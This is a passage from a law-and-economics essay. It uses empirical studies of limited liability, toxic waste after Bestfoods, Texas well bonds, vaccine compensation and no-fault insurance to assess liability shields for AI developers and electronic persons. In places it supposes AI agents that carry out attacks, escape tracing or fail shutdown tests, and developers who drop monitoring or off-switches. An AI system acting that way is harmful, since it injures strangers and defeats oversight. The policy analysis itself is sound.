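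This defence of limited liability works well for banks and suppliers, which can charge a risky company more, but less well for the victims of an explosion, who never agreed to give the company credit. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) notes that scholars generally admit that limited liability encourages companies to take excessive risks but accept this for the sake of efficient financing, and it disputes that efficient financing requires this.

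They propose that shareholders should pay whatever tort damages the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. Suppose an AI developer with $200 million in assets does $2 billion of harm. Its shareholders would owe the remaining $1.8 billion, and someone who held a millionth of the shares would owe $1,800. Investors could still ignore each other's wealth, since nobody would have to cover for a bankrupt fellow shareholder. Share prices would fall when a company took on dangerous work, which would give its managers a reason to avoid it. In the example, the shareholders would bear the full cost of the harm, so version C would cost them $30 million less.

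Critics replied that the proposal would fail in practice because a court in one state may have no power over shareholders in another state or country, and investors could move risky shares to people and companies beyond the court's reach. These objections are strong for a company with millions of shareholders but much weaker for a subsidiary with a single owner, because any court can find that owner.

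Easterbrook and Fischel observed that many benefits of limited liability, such as not having to monitor managers, do not extend to a parent company and its subsidiary (cited in Akey and Appel, 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). A parent already monitors its subsidiary, and a subsidiary doesn't need to attract strangers as investors. Easterbrook and Fischel used this to explain why courts are willing to hold parent companies liable but not individual shareholders.

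American courts pierce the corporate veil only on narrow grounds. They usually look for fraud, for a failure to keep the company's affairs separate from its owner's, or for a company that is its owner's "alter ego". A parent can appoint the directors, approve large purchases and set performance targets without losing its protection. Akey and Appel quote Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts, who found that too little capital "rarely, if ever, provides an independent basis" for piercing the veil. Owners who underfund an A-corp would therefore face little risk of liability unless a statute made deliberate underfunding a ground for piercing the veil, as the Ohio bill would for AI subsidiaries.

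The largest pollution cases cast doubt on the view of some defenders of limited liability that it probably does little harm because companies seldom leave their victims unpaid. American environmental authorities claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

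### Toxic waste after *Bestfoods*

A 1998 Supreme Court decision gave economists an unusual chance to see what parent companies do when their liability shrinks. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst sites. If a subsidiary could not pay, the government often tried to make its parent pay as an operator, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable. In three of the eleven regional circuits, a parent was liable if it had the ability to control the subsidiary. Four circuits required actual control, such as involvement in daily operations. The rest held a parent liable only if the court could pierce the corporate veil.

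In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both control tests. After the ruling, a parent company was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil or if the parent had itself operated the polluting facility. Parents in seven circuits gained protection, while those in the other four already had it.

Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each. About half the factories were in circuits where the law changed. They compared factories with the same parent, and factories that released the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's fortunes or in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

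In the five years after the decision, factories whose parent companies had gained protection put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. For factories with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Factories without a parent company showed no increase, so a local change in the economy or in public attitudes is unlikely to be the cause.

The factories became about 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, for example by replacing equipment. They did not produce more goods or employ more people. This is close to the choice between C and U, because the companies made the same product and saved money on prevention.

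The pattern also fits Shavell's theory. A parent needs protection only if its subsidiary cannot pay, and the extra pollution came from subsidiaries with poorer credit scores. The share of subsidiaries with "high risk" credit scores also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left their subsidiaries with less money, or the pollution may have made the subsidiaries poorer. Among publicly listed parents, those close to financial distress or already facing cleanup costs reacted most, as did those whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

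One limitation is that the factories reported their own emissions, although an official audit found their figures accurate to within 3% in most industries. Another is that nearly 85% of the reports showed no waste going into the ground. The study also measures pounds of waste, not accidents, and a company has much more direct control over how much waste it buries than over whether it has an accident.

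*Bestfoods* also provides evidence on whether a control test leads companies to give up control. The actual-control test penalised parents for supervising their subsidiaries closely, while the ability-to-control test did not. If parents had been neglecting safety to avoid liability under the actual-control test, abolishing it should have helped to reduce pollution. But pollution rose by similar amounts in both groups of circuits. After 1998, parents could supervise a factory's budgets and set its general policies without becoming liable, yet they did less to prevent pollution. Removing the penalty for control therefore did not make up for removing the liability. An AI law that protected developers whether or not they kept control might have the same result.

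Separate federal rules on handling toxic waste applied to working factories throughout this period but did not prevent the increase. This weakens the argument that a liability shield for AI would do no harm as long as regulators were watching.

### Small companies in dangerous industries

A company can also escape liability by leaving dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that can cause disease many years after exposure. A large company has a strong incentive to hand such work to a small one, because the claims will be enormous and the small company may have closed by the time they arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins link the tightening of American liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial increase in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

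Their result is suggestive, but a rise in the number of small companies does not prove that large ones were avoiding liability. An increase in liability can draw new firms into an industry through ordinary market forces even if every firm can pay its debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* casts further doubt on the link. It compared spills and other unintended releases of pollution across American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because bankruptcy partly sheltered them, but their number did not necessarily grow.

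The same study found that strict liability made spills less frequent and less severe overall, even though small firms could avoid part of the liability. The reduction appears only after allowing for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt strict liability.

AI development has a similar division of labour. A large developer can supply a model to a small company that turns it into an agent and sells it under its own name. If the law held only the small company liable, the large developer would not need a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Ringleb and Wiggins's argument applies better to a hidden flaw that causes harm years after release than to an attack that an agent carries out in a single night, because the small company will probably still exist right after the attack.

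### Texas oil wells

The most dramatic evidence comes from a law that made bankruptcy less useful as a way for oil companies to avoid cleanup costs. An oil company is supposed to plug a well when it runs dry, because an unplugged well may leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Thousands of small companies operate in Texas, and the smallest fifth had annual revenues of under $27,000 in the late 1990s. Such a company could hardly afford to plug one well, and it could go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well.

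A Texas law passed in June 2001 required every operator to post a bond, which guarantees money for cleanup. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this staggered schedule to compare companies that already had a bond with similar companies that did not yet need one.

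The results in the paper and in Boomhower's online appendix were large:

- The share of companies leaving the industry that year rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth.
- Companies that closed left about 65% fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated.
- Violations of the rules that protect water fell by about 25%.
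- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.
- Oil and gas output from the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers in Texas carried on much as before, while small ones committed fewer violations and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger companies took over most of the production of those that left, so drilling became a good deal safer with only a small loss of output.

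The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared the whole state before and after the law. The fall was still large, at 51%, when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The other Texas rule changes of 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, which makes them less likely to explain it.

The Texas effects are much bigger than those of *Bestfoods*, probably because the smallest oil companies had almost nothing to lose before the law changed. Most of the subsidiaries in Akey and Appel's study could pay at least some of their debts. A liability shield thus seems to weaken safety more when less money is available to pay claims. For an electronic person, that money would be its fund.

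More recent research suggests that companies can get around a bond if it is too small. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. For wells that went from a large company to a small one, the gap was about 9 points.

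Lower overheads explain some of these sales. A small company can make money from a well that a large one would close, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to keep producing. But this does not explain why idle wells stayed unplugged. The paper calls the other motive "liability shielding", in which a rich company sells a well to a poor one that may go bankrupt before paying to plug it. An AI developer could likewise sell an old model to a company with no money and no staff to monitor it.

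Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) reports that the cost of dealing with orphan wells in Texas has reached a record $202 million despite the bonding law. The wells have become more numerous, deeper and more expensive to plug. A legislature that required a fund for each AI system would similarly have to raise the amount as systems became more dangerous.

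Regulators may also be lenient with a company that cannot pay. *Too Liable To Regulate*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how regulators of mines and gas wells reduce enforcement against struggling companies because a fine could push them into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup. An AI regulator could face the same choice if the only company able to shut down a widely used system was near bankruptcy.

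### From companies to electronic persons

Mitja Kovač, a legal scholar at the University of Ljubljana, applied Shavell's result to machines in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An autonomous system with no assets is completely judgment-proof, so the threat of damages cannot make it more careful. Kovač therefore turns to remedies economists had already proposed for companies, including liability for the people and companies behind the machine and safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

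The comparison is useful, but it can obscure who decides on safety. In Shavell's model, the party that chooses how much care to take is also the one that cannot pay. With an AI system, the developer decides whether to build in monitoring and an off-switch, and a large developer may have plenty of money. Under strict liability, a developer with $10 billion would choose C in the earlier example. If victims could sue only an electronic person with a $200 million fund, the same developer would choose U. Electronic personhood could therefore create a judgment-proof problem where none existed.

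Easterbrook and Fischel's defence of limited liability gives little support for extending it to AI systems themselves. Limited liability already protects an AI company's shareholders, so the company can raise money from strangers. Giving the system its own limited liability would add a second layer of protection, between the developer and its product. This resembles the protection between a parent company and its subsidiary, where Easterbrook and Fischel thought many of the benefits of limited liability disappear.

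An electronic person would lack some of the restraints on companies. A subsidiary has managers who may refuse to do something reckless because they could lose their jobs, be sued personally or go to prison. It also has banks and suppliers that want to be paid. These restraints did not prevent the extra pollution after *Bestfoods*, since a parent can appoint the managers and control the budget, but they may have limited it to 5% to 9%. An electronic person might have no human managers, and nobody has yet tested, over months of real business, whether an AI manager would protect its assets as Arbel and colleagues expect.

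Software is also much easier to copy and abandon than a factory. Suppose a developer registers 100 copies of a system as separate electronic persons, each with a $3 million fund, instead of registering it once with $300 million. The total capital is the same, but the victims of an accident caused by one copy could collect only $3 million. The developer could then let that copy go bankrupt and continue to sell the others. A legislature could prevent this by making all copies of a system share one fund, though people would argue about whether a modified copy counts as the same system.

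Unlike an abandoned oil well, an abandoned AI agent may move, and it may leave no sign of who released it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a "disappearing defendant", whom victims cannot identify or catch, from a judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to raise the damages, but this fails if the defendant is also judgment-proof. Suppose that victims can trace U only half the time and that its fund holds $200 million. Its expected liability is $3 million, and doubling the damages from $2 billion to $4 billion would not change that, because $2 billion would already exhaust the fund.

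Large developers have more to lose than a small oil company or a shell company. They have customers, staff and a reputation, and some could pay several billion dollars in damages, so Texas is probably a poor guide to how they would behave. *Bestfoods* is a better guide. After that ruling, factories with publicly traded parents increased their pollution most, even though the government publishes each factory's emissions. The risk of bad publicity did not offset the weaker threat of liability. A large developer might care more about its reputation, since an AI accident would attract more attention than buried waste, but it could protect that reputation too by letting a little-known company release its riskiest systems.

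All this evidence concerns shields that weaken the incentive to be safe. Limited liability protects an owner equally whether its subsidiary is careful or careless, so it works like the caps in the earlier example. None of these companies received extra protection for losing control of a factory or a well. An autonomy-conditional shield would add a reward for losing control, so these studies probably understate the harm it would do.

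## What no-fault compensation has done to vaccine safety and accident rates

Limited liability saves companies money partly by leaving victims unpaid. A no-fault scheme pays victims, but the money may not come from whoever could have prevented the injury. If companies stayed just as careful under such schemes, there would be less reason to worry about an AI fund that released developers from lawsuits. The American programme for vaccine injuries is a close precedent for such a fund, because it shields manufacturers and is funded by a tax that does not vary with each vaccine's safety.

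### Why Congress protected vaccine makers

The DTP vaccine, against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), made those diseases so rare that parents began to worry more about its side effects. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there was a shortage of the vaccine.

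The number of lawsuits over the DTP vaccine was a poor guide to its danger. Geneticists later found mutations behind many of the seizure disorders that parents had blamed on it. Courts may also be bad at judging a vaccine's design. *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), in the magazine *Regulation*, argued that judges see the injured person but struggle to give proper weight to everyone the product protects, so lawsuits over design often increase the total risk to society.

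Full liability also burdens vaccine makers more than most manufacturers, because they cannot charge for all the benefits of their products. A vaccinated child protects classmates whose parents paid nothing for that child's dose. Congress could have made up the difference with a subsidy, but it limited lawsuits instead.

### How the programme works

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme opened in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the procedure:

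1. The injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 must do this before suing.
2. A special master, who acts much like a judge, decides the petition. The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation.
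3. A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. There are no punitive damages.
4. The claimant either accepts the result and gives up the right to sue, or rejects it and goes to court. Claimants who have waited 240 days without a decision can also withdraw and sue.

*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, gives totals up to 1 August 2026. People had filed 30,096 petitions. Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 succeeded and 13,360 failed. The fund had paid out about $5.7 billion, $5 billion of it to claimants and the rest to their lawyers, whom the programme often pays even when the petition fails.

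Lawyers have received about 11 cents of every dollar the fund has paid, compared with the 45 cents that Abraham and Rabin report for car accident lawsuits. But they received 31 cents per dollar in the 2025 financial year, partly because the average award is now much smaller. The fund's figures exclude the cost of the special masters and the government's lawyers, which Congress pays separately.

The programme is slower than Congress intended. The Act gives special masters 240 days to decide most cases, but HRSA says cases take two to three years on average. Claimants filed 62% more petitions in 2025 than in 2015, but the law still allows only eight special masters. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025.

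About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. This helps people whose cases are uncertain, but it also means the number of awards does not measure how many injuries vaccines caused.

The presumption of causation would be valuable in an AI scheme because victims may find it hard to prove which system harmed them. A table could include a presumption, for example, that an agent caused a break-in if its logs showed it was on the victim's network at the time. It would also need a presumption against developers who kept no logs, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to keep them.

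### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The basic shield and tax had not changed by May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. Covid-19 vaccines were still outside the programme, so people who believe those vaccines injured them must use a separate government scheme, which had received almost 11,000 such claims by March.

The government can change the injury table by regulation, so the programme is sensitive to politics. It added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017, removed them in January 2021 and then reversed that decision. Some news reports have speculated that the current health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism, although special masters have rejected the claim that vaccines cause it. Adding a common condition that vaccines do not cause could drain the fund without making any vaccine safer.

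In October 2026, Kennedy announced a wider initiative on vaccine injuries. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Better monitoring could find real problems sooner. But paying for reports will probably produce more of them even if vaccines are no more dangerous, so researchers will need to compare the new figures with earlier ones carefully.

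### A tax that ignores safety

The fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine therefore carries a tax of $2.25, and the maker of a safer version would owe the same amount.

HRSA's figures illustrate the effect on incentives. From 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about two people for every million doses distributed. (The figure in HRSA's summary is one, but its table lists 11,050 successful petitions and 5.65 billion doses.) The average award since 1988 is about $378,000. Suppose a company sells 10 million doses a year of a vaccine against one disease, and 20 recipients win awards of that size. The tax on those doses would raise $7.5 million, and the fund would pay out about $7.6 million. If the company redesigned the vaccine and halved the injuries, the fund would save about $3.8 million, but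 the tax would stay the same.

The manufacturer may not even bear the tax. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, pointed out that the price charged to buyers includes it. If the tax doesn't change how many doses people buy, it costs the manufacturer nothing.

Congress originally taxed different vaccines at different rates. Until 1997 the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 29 cents on a dose of polio vaccine. The rates depended on the type of vaccine, not the manufacturer's safety record, so a company with an unusually safe DTP vaccine gained no tax advantage over its competitors.

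Basing the tax on past awards would be difficult. Per dose, influenza vaccines have led to more than eight times as many awards as hepatitis A vaccines. But adults receive many of the influenza doses, and many adult claims are for shoulder injuries caused by a badly placed needle. A higher tax on influenza vaccines would charge the manufacturer for mistakes made by nurses and pharmacists. An AI fund would also have difficulty separating a developer's failures from those of its users.

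A government can also reward safety by publishing each company's record. HRSA instead groups the figures by type of vaccine to keep information about individual manufacturers and brands confidential. An AI fund could publish its payments by developer, which would help customers and insurers compare developers.

### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

The 1986 Act left some doubt about whether people could still sue over a vaccine's design. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP injection in April 1992, when she was six months old, and was later diagnosed with a seizure disorder and developmental delay. A special master rejected the family's petition but awarded them $126,800 for legal fees and costs. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

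The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and sold with proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that this provision bars every claim that a different design would have been safer. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that almost any side effect is avoidable if a court may consider a different vaccine, so Congress must have meant side effects that were unavoidable with the existing design.

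A vaccine manufacturer can still be liable for a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, and can owe punitive damages if it commits fraud or wrongfully withholds information. It therefore has a reason to follow the regulator's rules and disclose what it knows. The manufacturer keeps its protection by controlling its product carefully, which is the opposite of the incentive an autonomy-conditional shield creates.

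The justices disagreed about who would make companies improve vaccine designs. The majority pointed to federal research programmes and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines and can revoke a licence if one proves unsafe. Sotomayor replied that the FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether the company could have designed a better one. She warned of a "regulatory vacuum", especially for vaccines already on sale, because many have only one or two manufacturers and little competition.

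Sotomayor's objection matches Weil's doubt that regulators can make AI developers discover new safety methods. Scalia doubted that vaccine innovation would suffer, but he considered the question irrelevant because Congress had already made the choice.

The ruling changed little for successful claimants, because 99.8% of them had been accepting their awards. It mattered more to people whose petitions had failed. Few of them sued, but a single large verdict over a vaccine's design could have cost a company far more than the usual award.

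### Did vaccines become less safe?

Critics of the shield argue that it removed a reason to test vaccines thoroughly. Aaron Siri, a lawyer whose firm handles vaccine injury claims, noted in testimony to the US Senate that companies run the clinical trials for both vaccines and other drugs, but with other drugs they remain liable for injuries after licensing. A company that will pay for an undiscovered side effect does have more reason to look for it, but that doesn't establish whether vaccines actually became more dangerous.

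*Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (2017), by Baruch College economist Gayle DeLong, is the main study reporting that vaccines licensed after the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 were less safe than those licensed before it. The later vaccines had a significantly higher incidence of adverse events. DeLong then used Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that measured characteristics can explain and a part they cannot. She attributed the difference to the change in the law.

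The study's weak point is its data, which came from unverified reports to the government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report a health problem after vaccination, including an illness that would have happened anyway. Doctors also tend to report more about a new product than about one they have used for decades. Because VAERS only began in 1990, it recorded the older vaccines after years of use but the newer ones from their first day on sale. This difference alone could make the newer vaccines look less safe.

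Oaxaca decomposition cannot isolate the effect of the liability shield, because its unexplained part combines any effect of the law with everything the researcher has not measured, such as doctors' reporting habits. The two groups of vaccines also protect against different diseases and go to people of different ages. A researcher would need to compare similar vaccines with and without the shield, followed in the same way.

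Other research has been challenged for treating these reports as proof of harm. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts study tying sudden infant death syndrome to vaccinations* describes a study that a journal retracted for "serious methodological flaws" in its use of VAERS. The study's author strongly opposed the retraction.

DeLong's affiliations and research have also drawn criticism. In *Vaccines Cause Autism, Until You Look At The Data*, Neuroskeptic noted that she was a board member of SafeMinds, which the article calls an anti-vaccine group. The article also disputed the statistics in her 2011 paper linking vaccination to autism. In 2019 another journal retracted her paper on a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) and pregnancy. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction*, the editors had asked several experts to examine the paper after publication, and all of them found serious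 flaws in its analysis.

DeLong rejected the criticism in a reply quoted in a hostile blog post, Respectful Insolence's *Gayle DeLong responds to the retraction of her dumpster fire* (2019). She said that one reviewer had found her careful about the paper's limitations, and she thought the journal should have published her critics' letters alongside her answers. The retraction did not concern her study of liability. Her affiliations don't prove that study wrong, but they are a reason to want independent confirmation, which nobody has yet provided.

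A companion study, DeLong's *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?* (2018), suggests that the shield was worth money to manufacturers. It found that vaccine makers' share prices rose more on the licensing of a new vaccine after the Act than before it, while returns for drug companies that made no vaccines stayed the same. Investors would react this way if they expected fewer lawsuits, whether or not the companies became less careful.

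### How the vaccines themselves changed

Several vaccines became safer under the liability shield. The old DTP vaccine contained whole pertussis bacteria, which often caused fever and sore arms. Acellular vaccines use only purified parts of the bacteria and cause fewer of these reactions, although their protection fades sooner. The FDA licensed the first of them for older children in 1991 and for babies in 1996.

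Japan had been using the safer acellular vaccines since 1981, more than ten years before Hannah Bruesewitz received the whole-cell vaccine in 1992. Critics of the shield can cite this delay, but American regulators also wanted better evidence that acellular vaccines protected babies, and large European trials did not provide it until the mid-1990s. The shield alone therefore cannot explain the delay, and the eventual change does not prove that lawsuits would have made no difference.

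Polio vaccines are a clearer example of a change led by public officials. The oral vaccine contained a live, weakened virus that paralysed about eight Americans a year. Between 1997 and 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved the country to an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. The tax on manufacturers played no part in the decision.

Testing before release missed a danger of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself, compared with one of about 4,600 babies who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition, and the CDC told doctors to suspend use of the vaccine. Wyeth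 withdrew it in October. Follow-up studies confirmed the risk, which was roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated babies.

VAERS worked well here because officials treated the reports as a warning and then investigated. Regulators also learned from RotaShield's failure. Before the FDA licensed two replacement vaccines in 2006 and 2008, each manufacturer tested its vaccine in a trial of more than 60,000 babies. Despite the liability shield, they did much more safety testing than had been done for RotaShield, because the FDA would not otherwise have let them sell the vaccines.

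The shield may also have encouraged investment. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable. One was the 1986 Act, and the other two increased demand for hepatitis B and influenza vaccines. In 2004 she reported that the policies together were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials of vaccines for the diseases they affected, relative to trials for similar diseases they did not affect.

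Finkelstein's study does not show how much of this came from the liability shield, and the new vaccines in trials were not necessarily safer than existing ones. She also found no evidence that fundamental research increased. Companies seem to have spent the extra money on bringing existing technology to market. If AI developers responded the same way, a shield might bring more products to market without producing the new methods needed to control them.

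The vaccine record gives no reliable evidence that safety fell, but it cannot rule out a modest effect, because the Act covered the whole country at once and good data on side effects started only afterwards. Schemes that different states adopted in different years make better tests.

### Workers' compensation

At the start of the twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to prove the employer was negligent to get compensation. The employer could often win by blaming the worker or a colleague. Most states replaced this system between 1911 and 1920 with workers' compensation, under which the employer or its insurer pays fixed benefits for almost any injury at work. In return, workers lose most of their right to sue. Employers gain protection from large verdicts but pay for many more accidents.

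In a 1987 paper, the economic historian Price Fishback compared coal-mining states before and after they changed their liability laws. He found that, contrary to what a simple model of liability predicts, fatal accident rates rose when states made employers liable for more accidents, including when they adopted workers' compensation.

Fishback argues that this happened because mine owners had little control over the main danger. Miners worked in small groups in separate rooms, and a foreman might visit only once or twice a day. Most earned a fixed sum per ton, so they lost money whenever they stopped cutting coal to prop up the roof. Better compensation made an accident less ruinous for a miner's family, and some miners apparently took more risks. Owners now had a reason to stop them, but constant supervision would have cost too much.

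Factory employers, by contrast, chose the machines and could install guards on them. James Chelius found in the 1970s that deaths from machinery fell when states moved from negligence to workers' compensation. So the same kind of law seems to have improved safety where the employer controlled the danger and worsened it where the worker did.

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers is like the factory owner, since it designs the system and can change or stop every copy. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the mine owner, since other people decide how each copy runs. But the developer chose to publish the weights, whereas the mine owner could not easily have moved the miners to where a foreman could see them. Strangers whom an AI agent might harm are unlikely to take more risks because a fund might compensate them.

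Modern workers' compensation also shows that it matters how insurers set premiums. Small employers pay premiums based mainly on their industry's average record, while a large employer's premium depends more on its own accidents. In 1989 Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined survey data on workers with a new official count of workplace deaths by state and industry, and estimated that deaths would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

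Deaths are a better measure than injuries in this research. When benefits rise, workers may report more minor injuries and stay off work longer, which makes a workplace look more dangerous even if it isn't. Higher benefits don't inflate death counts in this way, because hardly any deaths go unreported and workers don't die in order to claim benefits.

Moore and Viscusi's result depends on comparing places with different benefits, and those places may also differ in other ways. But John Ruser's 1985 research supports their explanation. He found that higher benefits led to more reported injuries, and that the increase was smaller in industries with larger workplaces, where premiums follow each employer's record more closely. A scheme can therefore take away the right to sue and still reduce accidents, provided the party in control pays more when it causes more harm.

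### No-fault car insurance

In the early 1970s, more than a dozen American states limited lawsuits over car accidents. Under their no-fault laws, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. An injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough or the medical bills exceed a set amount. A careless driver is therefore less likely to pay for someone else's injury.

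In 1982, Elisabeth Landes estimated that the strictest no-fault car insurance laws raised road deaths by as much as 15%, which started a long debate. Other researchers later found no such effect. The early 1970s are hard to study because an oil crisis and a national speed limit changed how people drove at about the same time.

Three later studies had more years of data, but they still disagree:

- David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss (2001) examined fatal accident rates in all the states from 1982 to 1994. They allowed for the possibility that states with particular accident problems were more likely to choose no-fault, and found significantly higher death rates under it.
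- David Loughran (2001), at the research organisation RAND, compared trends in states that adopted no-fault with trends in states that kept ordinary liability. He found no effect on fatal accidents, and no sign that drivers became more careless or had more accidents overall.
- Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%.

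In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, Cohen and Dehejia's estimate would mean about 60 more. Loughran's finding is a good reason not to treat that number as settled. The studies probably disagree partly because it is hard to know what would have happened in the no-fault states without the change. Cummins and colleagues start in 1982, after most of the laws had taken effect, so they depend heavily on their model of why states chose no-fault. Loughran could observe states adopting no-fault, but they did so in the turbulent 1970s.

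The effect on drivers may well be small, because they have a strong reason to avoid a crash whatever the law says: they might die in it. They may also face a fine, a driving ban or a higher premium. An AI developer is in no physical danger when its product harms strangers, and it can calculate in advance how much it would save by dropping a control feature. A liability shield could therefore affect developers more than it affects drivers.

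Quebec went further than the American states in 1978, when it abolished lawsuits over injuries from car accidents and covered everyone through a public insurer that charged drivers a flat premium regardless of their driving record. Studies by Marc Gaudry and Rose Anne Devlin estimated that road deaths rose by roughly 7% to 10%. Gaudry attributed much of the increase to the flat premium, which made driving cheaper for the most dangerous drivers, and to the requirement that previously uninsured drivers buy insurance.

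Quebec later restored part of this incentive without bringing back lawsuits. From 1992, the public insurer charged drivers more if they had penalty points for traffic offences. Georges Dionne and colleagues found that this reduced offences by about 15%. Offences are easier to observe than deaths and much more common, so the insurer could respond to dangerous driving before anybody was hurt. An AI fund could similarly charge developers for near misses or failed shutdown tests, if it could observe them reliably.

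### Which features went with fewer accidents?

The schemes differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but their results follow a pattern.

| Scheme | Does the party in control pay more for causing more harm? | Can victims still sue? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | No, the tax is flat | Not over design | No reliable evidence of a decline, under strict regulation |
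| Workers' compensation in factories | Yes, through benefits or premiums | Mostly not | Fewer deaths |
| Early workers' compensation in coal mines | The employer pays, but miners controlled much of the danger | Mostly not | More deaths |
| American no-fault car insurance | Partly, through premiums | Only for more serious injuries | From no effect to about 6% more deaths |
| Quebec car insurance from 1978 | No, until the insurer began charging for penalty points | No | About 7% to 10% more deaths |

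In this comparison, who pays matters more than whether victims can sue. Factory workers lost most of their right to sue and became safer, because their employers started paying for nearly every accident. Results were worst where the people who controlled the danger paid no more for being careless, as in Quebec, or where people who could not control it paid, as in the mines. Price-Anderson's nuclear pool and Abraham and Rabin's plan for self-driving cars are both designed to make the companies in control pay at least part of the cost.

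Vaccines are the exception, since there is no good evidence that they became more dangerous even though their makers pay a flat tax and face few lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that the FDA and CDC supplied much of the pressure to keep vaccines safe that liability would otherwise have provided. A flat-rate fund for AI would need regulators with a similar role.

### Does AI have an equivalent of the vaccine regulator?

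A vaccine maker cannot sell a vaccine until the FDA has reviewed its trials and approved it. The maker usually needs permission to change the manufacturing method later, and the *Bruesewitz* majority counted more than 90 FDA regulations on manufacturing, some of which cover factory plumbing and ventilation. No American statute requires an AI developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get approval before release.

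Some parts of a regulatory system for AI are beginning to appear, such as the audits and incident reports that Illinois will require. But the audits mostly hold developers to their own safety frameworks, as if the FDA let each vaccine company write its own safety standard.

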